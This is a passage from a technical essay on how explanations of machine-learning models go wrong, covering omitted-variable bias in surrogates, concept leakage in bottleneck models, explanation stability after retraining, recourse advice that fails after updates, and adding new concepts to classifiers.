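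Even a very large $\Delta$ contains only changes to fields already in the input. For an image classifier those fields are pixels, and small changes to a few pixels won't give a bird a white belly. A missing phone number is covered only if the record has a field that shows whether the number is missing. When the fraud team starts recording typing speed and retrains the model, the old inputs have no entry for typing speed, so no $\delta$ can change it. Running ROPE again on the new model doesn't help unless someone adds typing speed to the list of fields.

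## How a missing term shifts the blame to the wrong factor

When typing speed starts to affect a fraud model, the team will probably refit the surrogate to the retrained model's outputs. Suppose nobody adds a term for typing speed, and fast typists also tend to make larger payments. The best-fitting weights will then attribute part of typing speed's effect to payment size, and the rest will show up as error. The refitted surrogate matches the retrained model better than the old one did, but it now misstates the effect of payment size, which the old one may have had right.

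Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and for a linear surrogate there is an exact formula for it.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose the model's score is a linear function of some named factors $x$ and one new factor $z$:

$$f = \beta^\top x + \gamma z$$

The surrogate has a constant and a weight for each factor in $x$, but no term for $z$. Engineers choose its weights to minimise the average squared difference from the model's score. To find those weights, split $z$ into the part that a linear formula in $x$ can predict and a remainder $e$:

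$$z = \alpha_0 + \alpha^\top x + e, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{Var}(x)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)$$

The remainder averages zero and is uncorrelated with every factor in $x$. Substituting this into the model gives

$$f = \gamma\alpha_0 + (\beta + \gamma\alpha)^\top x + \gamma e$$

No linear formula in $x$ can account for any of the last term, so the best surrogate consists of the terms before it. Its weights are $\beta + \gamma\alpha$ instead of the model's $\beta$, so the weight on each named factor is wrong by $\gamma$, the effect of the new factor, times the amount $z$ tends to rise with that named factor when the other named factors are held fixed.

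A more flexible surrogate doesn't avoid the problem. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, among surrogates of any form, the one with the lowest squared error averages the model's output over the missing factors, given the ones that remain. So if debt helps predict $z$, even an ideal surrogate without $z$ will attribute some of $z$'s effect to debt.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model computes the score

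$$2 \times \text{income} - \text{debt} - 3z$$

and approves applicants who score above 0. Income and debt are independent of each other and standardised, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The factor $z$ is 1 for applicants who use a new instalment product and 0 for everyone else. Nobody used the product before, so $z$ was a dormant factor, and the surrogate $2 \times \text{income} - \text{debt}$ was exactly right.

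Now 20 percent of applicants use the product. Its use is uncorrelated with income but has a correlation of 0.5 with debt. The variance of $z$ is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, so its standard deviation is 0.4 and its covariance with debt is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The best linear prediction of $z$ is then $0.2 + 0.2 \times \text{debt}$. Multiplying this by $-3$ and adding it to the other terms gives the refitted surrogate:

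$$2 \times \text{income} - 1.6 \times \text{debt} - 0.6$$

The surrogate explains 86 percent of the variance in the scores, leaving 1.08 of 7.64 unexplained. The old surrogate, which has the correct weights for income and debt, would explain only 76 percent. A team that chose between the two by fit would replace the correct weight on debt with an incorrect one.

Consider an applicant with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.8 who uses the product.

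| | Model | Refitted surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Debt | −0.8 | −1.28 |
| Instalment product | −3.0 | no term |
| Constant | 0 | −0.6 |
| **Score** | **−2.8** | **−0.88** |
| Score with average debt | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| Score without the product | +0.2 | −0.88 |

The model and the surrogate both refuse the applicant, so a measure of output agreement counts this case as a success. But the surrogate attributes the refusal to debt and predicts approval if the applicant reduces it to the average. The model would still refuse. With the product term, an applicant with this income would need a debt more than two standard deviations below the average to be approved. Without that term, the model would have approved the loan at the applicant's current debt.

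The refit also affects people who have never used the product. A non-user with the same income and debt scores 0.2 and gets the loan, but the surrogate predicts a refusal because of debt.

The weight on debt now depends on who uses the product as well as on the model. If the product became popular with people who have little debt, and the correlation changed to −0.5, refitting would give debt a weight of −0.4 even though the model had not changed. In an experiment on synthetic data, Lakkaraju and colleagues changed the correlations between a network's inputs after fitting explanations to it. The explanations' agreement with the network fell most for MUSE, closely followed by LIME and SHAP, while for ROPE it fell by less than 10 percent.

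Blame can even shift to a factor that is uncorrelated with the missing one. If income and debt had a correlation of 0.5, and product use were still uncorrelated with income, the refitted weights would be 2.4 for income and −1.8 for debt. Among people with equal debt, those with higher incomes would be less likely to use the product, so the refit would attribute part of the effect of not using it to income.

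Feature attribution can also shift credit between fields, depending on how it handles correlations. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) trained a linear model on four fields from a health survey, leaving out body mass index. "Observational" SHAP, which takes account of correlations between fields, still gave body mass index some of the credit and gave the other fields less. "Interventional" SHAP, which breaks those correlations, gave it none. The observational version can help detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive field its developers excluded, but it is the wrong version for telling an applicant which fields the model used.

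An auditor who suspects a particular factor can fit the model with and without it and compare the weights. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes this method for finding out whether a model uses one feature as a stand-in for another. In the lender's surrogate, adding a term for the product would move the weight on debt from −1.6 back to −1. The comparison is harder to interpret with fitting methods that penalise large weights, such as ridge regression, because they can split the weight between two closely correlated features even when both are included.

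### Concept scores that carry more than their names

In the lending example, the blame shifts to a factor that already correlates with the missing one among applicants. A neural network can create such a correlation during training. This is a problem for concept bottleneck models, the bird classifiers from the first section that score named concepts and then use those scores to choose a species. The scores are usually graded, so a photo might get 0.91 for "hooked beak" rather than a plain yes. If choosing the species requires information that no concept covers, training can store it in the exact values of the scores. Researchers call this leakage.

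*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and during training the model can learn to encode this in its score for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects that score would then also change the information about spread that the model uses.

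The clearest demonstration is an older experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). Each case had three independent numbers, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive. The concepts were "the first is positive" and "the second is positive", with the third left out. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, while the concept model, which used its own scores for them, reached 0.999. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each of the two concept scores also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the true values contain no information about it. The first concept appeared more important to the answer than it was, so blame shifted even though the factors were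 uncorrelated.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same problem in real photographs. CUB, the standard test for these models, has 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. Classifiers given only the human annotations of 112 concepts for each photo identified at most 37.5 percent of species correctly, compared with a reported accuracy of over 70 percent for widely used concept models.

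A concept embedding model shows the user a score for each concept but passes a longer list of numbers to the classifier. One such model, trained on the annotations of individual photos, identified 67.5 percent of species. A new classifier that saw only the displayed scores identified 52.2 percent, and one that saw those scores rounded to yes or no identified 38.8 percent, close to what the human annotations support. So roughly 15 points of accuracy came from information missing from the displayed scores, and another 13 from their exact values.

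Rounding doesn't always fix the problem. It lowered an ordinary concept bottleneck model's accuracy by only 5 points, from 57.2 to 52.1 percent. Not all accuracy above 37.5 percent is suspect, however, because only one person annotated each photo, and a network may detect how curved a beak is where the annotator could only tick "curved".

In another test, which is harder to explain away, they blurred the part of the bird that each concept referred to. On a scale from 0 to 1, the embedding model's concept scores fell by only 0.034 on average, which was 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the concept's part changed the predicted species in 19.4 percent of the cases tested. The model's decisions therefore depended on parts of the picture that hardly affected its explanations when blurred.

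Another experiment used a model that computes each concept score from one small patch of the image, which made it possible to see which patch it used. When trained on labels that were identical for every photo of a species, the model scored many body, wing and tail concepts from patches showing the head. The head is a good guide to the species, and the species determined all the labels. So a high score for a certain wing pattern might actually be based on the bird's head. Training on annotations of individual photos reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it.

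Leakage is hard to detect from accuracy alone. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on computer-generated pictures of shapes. Both models got every concept and every answer right. But when the researchers replaced the concept scores with the true values, one model performed as well as a classifier trained on true values, while the other's accuracy was 67 points lower. When they removed a significant fraction of the concepts from the vocabulary, leakage was higher in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared.

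### Measuring how complete a vocabulary is

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the usual definition. A set of concepts $C$ is complete for predicting an outcome $Y$ from an input $X$ if

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The condition means that someone who already knows the concepts learns nothing more about the outcome from the input. For an explanation, $Y$ should be the model's output rather than the true outcome, because a term can help predict outcomes without being a factor in the model, as prompt treatment does in the pneumonia example.

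Parisini and colleagues recommend training several classifiers on the true concept values and checking their accuracy. On their five datasets, removing concepts lowered accuracy from essentially 100 percent to between 66 and 84 percent. Low accuracy may also mean the classifier is too simple to combine the concepts properly, so the test should include flexible classifiers.

*Continual Learning Without Continual Training* (Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo, 2026) takes another approach, measuring how much of the useful information in a model's whole internal representation remains when the classifier sees only the scores for its named concepts. The results were 0.97 and 0.92 on two tests with handwritten digits and 0.93 on chest X-rays. Even so, the concepts in the test that scored 0.92 describe pen strokes and can't distinguish some 4s with open tops from 7s. Narayanan and colleagues paired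 such 4s with the 7s whose concept scores were most similar. With the whole representation, the classifier got both digits right in 85 percent of pairs, but with only the concepts, it called both digits 7 in 88 percent. The true gap may be larger, because the concept scores are graded and could contain leaked information.

Leakage can be measured directly. For concept $i$, Parisini and colleagues compare how much the model's score $\hat{c}_i$ and the true value $c_i$ each reveal about the answer $y$:

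$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer, so the result lies between 0 and 1. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses the same idea but compares how well simple classifiers perform when given the scores and when given the true values.

A low leakage score doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed this score, averaged over concepts, for four types of concept model. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523 and the worst scored 0.1084. The best scored 0.0017, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of its concepts, so nothing had leaked into them.

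Completeness also depends on which cases the model scores. The lender's vocabulary of income and debt was complete while nobody used the instalment product, but explained 86 percent of the variance once people did. If only 1 percent of applicants used the product, and its use were uncorrelated with debt, the figure would be above 98 percent. The explanation would still omit a factor that takes 3 points off the score of every applicant who uses the product. A single completeness score for all customers can therefore hide the omission, so it is better to calculate one for each group, especially for new kinds of customer.

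### Reporting "other reasons"

One remedy is to show the residual as a separate item. For the refused applicant, the model's score is −2.8 and the surrogate's is −0.88, so the explanation would include "other reasons: −1.92". This is the largest item, so the applicant can see that income and debt don't account for the refusal. If the residual stays fixed, the explanation no longer predicts approval at average debt, because $0.4 - 1.92$ is below zero.

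But the product lowered the score by 3, not 1.92. Of the remaining 1.08, 0.48 is in the debt item and 0.6 is in the constant. The applicant would conclude that cutting debt to about one standard deviation below average is enough, when debt would have to be two below. And no one could tell from "other reasons" that the product is the cause.

The residual is least useful when the new factor is closely correlated with an old one. At a correlation of 0.5, 25 percent of the variance in the product's effect is attributed to debt and the rest to the residual. At 0.9, 81 percent is attributed to debt, so only 19 percent is left as a warning. The residual is also smaller for users with more debt. A user whose debt is 3 would see "other reasons: −0.6", although the product lowered that person's score by 3 as well.

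An auditor can still use the residual to limit how wrong the named terms might be. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, prove for a wide range of causal estimates that an assumption about the most that omitted variables could explain is enough to bound the bias. In the lending example, if the missing factor has a correlation of $\rho$ with debt and none with income, the error in the weight on debt has size

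$$\sqrt{1.08} \times \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

where 1.08 is the variance of the residual. If the auditor assumes that $\rho$ is at most 0.5, the error is at most 0.6. If it could be 0.9, the error could be 2.1, which is larger than the weight itself. The lender can measure the residual, but it has to guess the correlation with a factor that it hasn't identified.

The lender could get a better explanation by changing the cases used to fit the surrogate. An engineer could shuffle the debt figures among real applicants, leave the rest of each record alone, run the model and fit the surrogate to the results. This breaks the link between debt and use of the product, even if the engineer doesn't know about the product. The surrogate becomes $2 \times \text{income} - \text{debt} - 0.6$, with the correct weight on debt, and the residual is −2.4 for every user of the product and +0.6 for everyone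 else. On real applicants it explains 81 percent of the variance rather than 86, so the explanation is better but the fit is worse. Shuffling can also produce impossible applicants, and it isn't clear how to shuffle wings among photographs of birds.

In concept models, the equivalent of the residual is a set of extra, unnamed internal numbers that training can use for whatever the concepts leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues added such a set to their model, hoping it would learn the missing third concept. It didn't do so reliably. Across repeated runs, its AUC for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4. Adding the set did make the named scores somewhat less predictive of the missing concept, lowering their AUC from 0.75 to about 0.69, but that AUC was about 0.65 even when the vocabulary was complete.

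Espinosa Zarlenga is more optimistic. He argues that real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, so a model limited to its concepts will be inaccurate, and that leakage is "benign" if the extra information stays separate from the concepts. He tested this on the bird photos with a model that had only 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers, which he trained to give good answers when someone replaces its concept scores with the true values. It identified 73.3 percent of species, compared with 47.6 percent for a model limited to the concepts, and correcting its concept scores improved its answers. For each species, about 4.3 of its five largest weights matched those of the concept-only model, close to the 4.5 or so shared by two concept-only models trained separately. Without the special training, only 2 matched.

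This is good evidence that the right training can stop a residual from distorting the named terms, but the explanation is still incomplete. The extra 26 points of accuracy presumably come from the 500 unnamed numbers, which could have a large combined effect even if each has a small weight. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can come to rely on such numbers so heavily that it effectively bypasses its concepts.

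Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage would be much less accurate and explain no more. This is a reasonable argument for someone who wants an accurate classifier that people can correct. It is less helpful to a refused borrower, who needs to know how large the residual was in their own case and, if it was large, what it contained.

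## Whether old explanations survive retraining

Retraining a model can harm people who act on an explanation of the earlier version. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that tells a woman it refused her loan mainly because of her low income. She raises her income and applies again, but the lender has since retrained its model, which now gives most weight to her credit score.

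For example, suppose the old model computes 3 × income + credit score, the updated model computes income + 3 × credit score, and both approve anyone who scores above 0. An applicant starts at −1 on each factor and raises her income by 1.5. The old model would score her 0.5 and approve her, but the updated model scores her −2.5 and rejects her. If she had raised her credit score by 1.5 instead, the updated model would have approved her.

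The lender's explanation was faithful, and it remains true that the old model refused the applicant mainly because of her income. But after the update, she could no longer rely on that explanation to work out how to get a loan. If the lender reruns its explanation method, it can correctly tell her that her credit score caused the second refusal, but she has already spent effort on her income. Whether a method stays faithful when someone reruns it is therefore a separate question from whether its earlier explanations are true of the updated model.

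### A fraud detector over four periods

Ozechi's study of card fraud has evidence on both. The first section described its test of a fixed detector, but Ozechi also retrained the detector and tested the old explanations on the updated versions.

The detector is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random until each transaction is alone. A transaction that takes few splits to isolate is unusual, so it gets a high anomaly score. The explanation method follows a transaction through the splits and credits the feature used in each one, with more credit for splits that separate the transaction from most of the others.

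For the fixed detector, replacing the five top-ranked features with typical values changed the score by an average of 3.49 percent in the first of the four later periods and 3.17 percent in the last, the 9.1 percent decline reported earlier. Retraining did not prevent a decline. Ozechi trained four more detectors, and the effect of replacing the top features in their own explanations fell by 3.5 to 10.7 percent over the same periods. The top five features accounted for only 17 to 18 percent of the fixed detector's total importance, so even a new explanation left out most of what determined the score.

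Ozechi next compared the old detector's explanations with those of the updated detectors. The table shows how much the updated detector's score changed after each replacement.

| Period | Top five from a fresh explanation | Top five from the old explanation | Five random features | Old effect as a share of fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.19% | 75% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.19% | 72% |
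| 3 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.19% | 77% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.21% | 72% |

The old explanations had about 14 to 16 times the effect of random features, and the gap between old and fresh explanations did not widen. Ozechi concludes that an old explanation becomes less precise but not invalid, and recommends regenerating explanations after every update if they have to be accurate.

The recommendation is sensible, but an old explanation can get 72 to 77 percent on this test while omitting the updated model's most important factor. Suppose an explanation may list only one feature. In the updated model, the feature from the old explanation moves the model's score by 3, and a new one moves it by 4. The old explanation then gets 75 percent.

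The study also didn't introduce a wholly new factor, because Ozechi fixed the 376 features at the start. An isolation forest trains without fraud labels, so retraining can't make it rely more on a feature because that feature has become a better sign of fraud. Retraining could change the reasons behind predictions much more in a model trained on known frauds.

It also isn't clear how Ozechi retrained the detectors in the comparison. The methods section describes detectors trained on one later period each, while the results section describes detectors trained on all the data up to a given period. These are probably two different sets of detectors, because the single-period detectors' own explanations moved their scores by only 2.9 to 3.3 percent in the periods they were trained on, compared with 3.6 to 4.1 percent in the table. If the cumulative data included the original training period,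 that period made up 86 percent of the first updated detector's data and 60 percent of the last one's. With so much shared data, the old explanations should carry over to the updated detectors fairly well.

Ozechi worked alone, with one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method, and acknowledges that the results may not generalise. In this study, faithfulness and detection performance fell together. The fixed detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, dropped from 0.27 to 0.20. The paper nonetheless concludes that detection metrics do not reveal a loss of faithfulness, which may be true in general.

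### What determines how much the reasons change

Meyer and colleagues approached the problem mathematically. They take the explanation of a case to be the gradient, meaning how fast the model's output changes as each input field changes. A neural network has weights $\theta_1$ after training on the old data and $\theta_2$ after further training on slightly different data. To measure the shift, they pair each old case with a new one so that the pairs are as close as possible, and take the average distance $d$ within pairs. They prove that

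$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{\gamma}} + C$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the old network's loss can change as the inputs change, and $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. $C$ is small if the network can fit both datasets about equally well.

In the proof, moving the cases by an average distance $d$ can raise the old network's loss by at most $Ld$. Weight decay makes the loss curve upwards around its minimum, so weights at a distance $r$ from the new minimum have a loss at least $\gamma r^2$ higher than the minimum loss. The old weights therefore can't be far from the new ones. Quadrupling the weight decay halves the first term of the bound, and quadrupling $d$ doubles it.

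A second result connects the weights to the explanations. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, the average change in the gradient is at most

$$\big(\|\theta\| + \beta\,\phi(\theta)\big)\times\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|$$

where $\|\theta\|$ and $\phi(\theta)$ measure the size of the weights, averaged along the line from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. The number $\beta$ is the greatest curvature of the activation function, which each unit of the network applies to its input. The popular ReLU function has a sharp corner, so it has no finite $\beta$. Softplus is a rounded version, and the rounder it is, the smaller $\beta$ gets. Explanations should therefore change little if the shift is small, the weight decay is strong and the activation function is smooth.

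The proofs assume that the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum and that training finds a unique minimum. Meyer and colleagues say that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that they intend the bounds as qualitative guides rather than tight estimates.

The bounds also compare only networks with the same input fields, so they don't cover an update that adds a new field such as typing speed. The distance $d$ depends only on the inputs, so it is zero if the same kinds of applicants start to repay at different rates, even though a change in the retrained model's reasons may then be justified.

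### Stable according to which method?

Meyer and colleagues trained networks with five layers of 50 units on three datasets. For one dataset, of national life-expectancy figures, they trained first on the years before 2012 and then on all years. When they retrained from scratch, the average change in the gradient was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with a little and 0.003 with more. Test accuracy stayed between 92.5 and 93.9 percent. With a little weight decay, replacing ReLU with the smooth softplus function reduced the change from 0.150 to 0.076 and lowered accuracy by one or two points.

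The hundredfold reduction probably overstates the benefit. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which tends to shrink the gradients, and small gradients can't change by much. A refused applicant receives a short list of reasons, so the ranking of features matters more to her than the size of the gradients. The share of top-ranked features that the old and new networks had in common, with matching signs, rose only from 63 to 73 percent.

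Training the old network further changed its weights less than training a new one from scratch did (1.53 versus 3.50), but the gradients changed by similar amounts (0.122 versus 0.150). Limiting the complexity of decision trees and related models, which the theory doesn't cover, made explanations more stable in some tests but not in others.

The choice of explanation method made a larger difference. Meyer and colleagues added a little random noise to data on applicants for home-equity credit and retrained the networks. They then counted the applicants who kept the same top three features with the same signs. The share was 7 percent for plain gradients, 18 percent for LIME, 19 percent for SHAP and 90 percent for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over small random variations of a case.

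All four methods were explaining the same kind of update, so SmoothGrad's score doesn't mean that the networks themselves changed less. A stability score can't show whether SmoothGrad picked out broad behaviour that persisted or averaged away a change that mattered to particular applicants.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found a similar problem with chest X-rays. They compared heat maps from three image classifiers before and after fine-tuning, using only the 2,430 images that all three classified correctly both times. With a method called LayerCAM, the old and new maps overlapped most for InceptionV3 (0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.70 for DenseNet201). With Grad-CAM++, they overlapped most for DenseNet201 (0.69, against 0.64 for InceptionV3). The third classifier, ResNet50V2, came last with both methods,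 so Elangovan and Ting overstate the result when they call it a complete reversal. Still, it shows that a developer could make InceptionV3 look more or less stable by choosing the method.

Neither experiment tested faithfulness, so a team that reruns an explanation method after a model update still needs intervention tests to learn whether the new explanations are faithful.

### Advice that stops working

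Researchers call advice on how to turn a refusal into an approval "algorithmic recourse". In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) say they are the first to study what happens to such advice when changes in the data lead to a new model. Standard methods look for the change that would get the applicant approved with the least effort, which tends to put her just over the line between refusal and approval. If retraining moves that line slightly, she may be refused again. Rawal and colleagues prove that, if the line moves at random, advice that takes less effort to carry out is more likely to fail.

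For a linear model they also derive a failure rate. Suppose that applicants who follow the advice clear the line by an average margin $m$, that the margins have an exponential distribution, and that the line moves against them by $\delta$. The share whose advice fails is then

$$1-e^{-\delta/m}$$

If the decision boundary moves by half the average margin, about 39 percent of the advice fails. This formula uses an exponential distribution, which assumes that the search for advice is equally likely to stop at every step. Real methods may not search this way, so the formula is better as an illustration than as a forecast.

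Ferrario and Loi had earlier called such failures "unfortunate counterfactual events", a term that *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) discusses. The applicant with the higher income experienced one. Later research has identified causes that were not present in her case.

Advice based on an explanation can stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose model favours job applicants who are active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The company tells rejected applicants to be more active there, and many use tools that generate activity automatically. GitHub activity then stops indicating skill, so the retrained model no longer uses it. The explanation was faithful to the old model, but it no longer applies because applicants acted on it.

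König and colleagues simulated retraining with college admissions data, using a model that predicted first-year grades. After the model was retrained on data that included people who had followed its advice, acceptance of those people fell by nearly 80 percent under two standard methods. This was a hard test, because the researchers deliberately made it easier to change a symptom of ability than a cause of it. When the advice covered only causes, acceptance did not fall in any of their experiments. But they also construct a theoretical case in which advice to get a degree fails, because the people who follow it are less able in a way that the model can't observe.

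Advice can fail even when the model isn't updated. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, keep the classifier fixed and show that an applicant's other circumstances can drift while she carries out the advice. Competition can also make advice fail. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025), rejected candidates reach the score they were told to aim for, but one is still rejected because another candidate did the same and a stronger newcomer applied. In both cases the explanation of the model may have been right throughout, and the mistake was to treat it as a guarantee of future results.

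### Protecting applicants without freezing the reasons

People who act on advice benefit if a model's reasons stay the same, but the reasons should change when a new factor matters. A lender can keep them stable by training the model so that its behaviour changes little, in which case the old reasons are still true. But if it instead picks an explanation method whose output changes little, it may keep giving the old reasons after they have become false. It could, for example, tell the applicant again that her income was too low.

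Stabilising the model also has a drawback. Meyer and colleagues recommend the strongest weight decay that doesn't reduce accuracy, but overall accuracy, like an overall completeness score, can stay high even when a factor that affects few people is left out.

A lender could instead advise people to improve by more than the current model requires. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi studied this on 39 datasets in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026). Advice that was more likely to stay valid after an update generally pushed people towards the parts of the data where most outcomes are favourable, which tend to reflect how the majority behaves. It also tended to widen the gap between demographic groups in how much effort people needed to follow it.

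Ganesh and colleagues propose that lenders take on part of the burden. Several models can be about equally accurate and still treat a given applicant differently, so a lender can train $k$ of them and deploy the one that honours the most earlier advice. If each model would honour a particular applicant's advice with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

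$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.3$ and ten models, the chance that at least one keeps her advice valid is 97 percent. But the lender can deploy only one model, and the one that keeps her advice valid may invalidate someone else's. In their experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models increased the share of advice that stayed valid, mostly where that share had been moderate, but it could not always keep everyone's advice valid.

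This is a good compromise because it preserves the old reasons only where the data do not clearly support new ones. If a new factor greatly improves accuracy, no model that ignores it will be among the candidates, and the reasons will change as they should. The lender can then protect earlier applicants outside the model, for example by recording the advice it gave and approving anyone who carries it out within a stated period, whatever the updated model's score. The lender would bear the cost of some loans the updated model would refuse, but it could still give new applicants that model's actual reasons.

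## Adding terms to a model built on named concepts

A lender can give applicants its model's actual reasons only if it has terms for those reasons. A surrogate can lack a term for one of them without anyone noticing, because it is separate from the model it explains. In a concept bottleneck model, the terms are part of the model that produces the decisions.

### How a decision passes through the terms

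In the bird classifiers described earlier, a neural network $g$ scores the input $x$ for each named concept, and a second step, usually a linear formula, turns those scores into a decision:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad s_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,\hat c_j$$

Here $\hat c_j$ is the score for concept $j$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that concept for decision $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. The model chooses the decision with the highest $s_k$. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers train the model. They first fit the network to labels for the concepts in each example, then fit the formula to the right answers, using only the concept scores as inputs.

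Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, give an example from a bird classifier. The concept "yellow crown" has a weight of about 0.21 for the Prothonotary Warbler and −0.40 for the Hooded Warbler. A photo of a Prothonotary Warbler scores 2.97 for this concept, which adds 0.63 to the Prothonotary Warbler's score and subtracts 1.19 from the Hooded Warbler's. A photo of a Hooded Warbler scores even higher for the concept, 3.13, which favours the Prothonotary Warbler by 1.92 points. The model misclassifies this second photo, and the explanation correctly includes "yellow crown" among the reasons for the mistake.

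The main argument for building a model on named concepts is that explaining it doesn't require fitting a separate imitation, which could stop matching the model.

However, people can only read the second step. Setting the first photo's "yellow crown" score to zero shrinks the gap between the two species by exactly 1.82. The effect of recolouring the crown in the photo is much harder to predict, because an ordinary neural network computes the score. As the experiments on leakage showed, a score can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest.

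### What a new term requires

To add "webbed feet" to a bird classifier, engineers need a detector that scores photos for webbed feet and weights that connect the score to each species, including those the classifier already knows. They also have to check that the detectors for the old terms still measure what they did before.

Engineers who add a term for a new species can easily overlook the weights for old species. Suppose a classifier has two classes, duck and pigeon, and its only term is "small body". Both birds are small and both classes are scored as 2 × small body, so the classifier cannot tell them apart. Then geese arrive, along with the term "webbed feet". If engineers score geese as 3 × webbed feet and change nothing else, the classifier will label every duck a goose, because a duck scores 3 as a goose and only 2 as a duck. They can fix this by subtracting 2 × small body from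 the goose score, but ducks and pigeons will still tie. To separate them, the engineers have to use the new term for an old species, for example by scoring ducks as 2 × small body + 2 × webbed feet − 1.

| Photo | Duck score, old weights | Duck score, new weights | Pigeon score | Goose score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck (small, webbed feet) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pigeon (small, no webbed feet) | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
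| Goose (large, webbed feet) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Ji and colleagues measured this effect by adding classes in ten phases. When they let old classes use terms added later, accuracy on those classes rose by 7.4 points for birds and 6.6 points for aircraft models.

These weights matter even more in lending. A lender that adds a term for the instalment product still chooses between approval and refusal, so every weight on the new term connects it to an existing decision. Most research on adding terms studies image classifiers, where new terms are added along with new classes, so it is only indirect evidence about lending.

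### Training a detector after the old photos are gone

Companies may have to delete old training data for privacy or storage reasons, so the photos of ducks may be gone by the time someone thinks of the term "webbed feet". Researchers simulate this by dividing a dataset's classes into phases and deleting each phase's photos when it ends. They usually report the model's accuracy on all classes seen so far, averaged over the phases.

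Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old*, developed a method called CONCIL for this. It trains the whole model on the first phase and then freezes the network that extracts visual features. A fixed random transformation turns those features into a longer list. The detectors come from ridge regression:

$$W = \Big(\sum_i Z_i^\top Z_i + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_i Z_i^\top C_i$$

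$Z_i$ contains the features of the photos in phase $i$, $C_i$ contains human labels for their concepts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Each new phase only adds terms to the two sums, so CONCIL can update the weights without the old photos. The weights are the same as if it had fitted all the photos together.

That guarantee is less useful for a new term. Nobody labelled the earlier duck photos for webbed feet, and CONCIL's formula in effect fills in zeros, which mean "absent". Suppose 100 duck photos are followed by 100 goose photos labelled as having webbed feet, and the feet look identical in all of them. The regression is fitted to 100 zeros and 100 ones for the same feet, so it gives both birds a score of about 0.5.

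CONCIL also applies a second random transformation between the concept scores and the classifier. The classifier's weights therefore apply to random mixtures of concepts, which makes it hard to tell how much a concept such as "webbed feet" contributed to a decision.

CONCIL prevents much of the forgetting that usually happens when a network learns new classes. On the CUB bird photos, its concept accuracy stayed at about 82 percent from the second phase to the ninth, while a conventional concept model's fell from 74 to 65 percent. By the ninth phase, CONCIL identified 60 percent of species correctly and the conventional model 15 percent.

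*CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) does not require human labels. A language model generates terms for the new classes, and a filter removes near-duplicates. A vision-language model, which represents images and text in a comparable form, then scores how well each photo fits each term. The detectors learn to reproduce these scores. For old terms, a penalty discourages the updated detectors from scoring the new photos differently than the previous detectors did.

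To find weights for old species, CI-CBM invents substitutes for the deleted photos. It keeps the average features $\mu$ of each species, finds the most similar new species, and shifts that species' features:

$$\hat z_{\text{duck}} = z_{\text{goose}} - \mu_{\text{goose}} + \mu_{\text{duck}}$$

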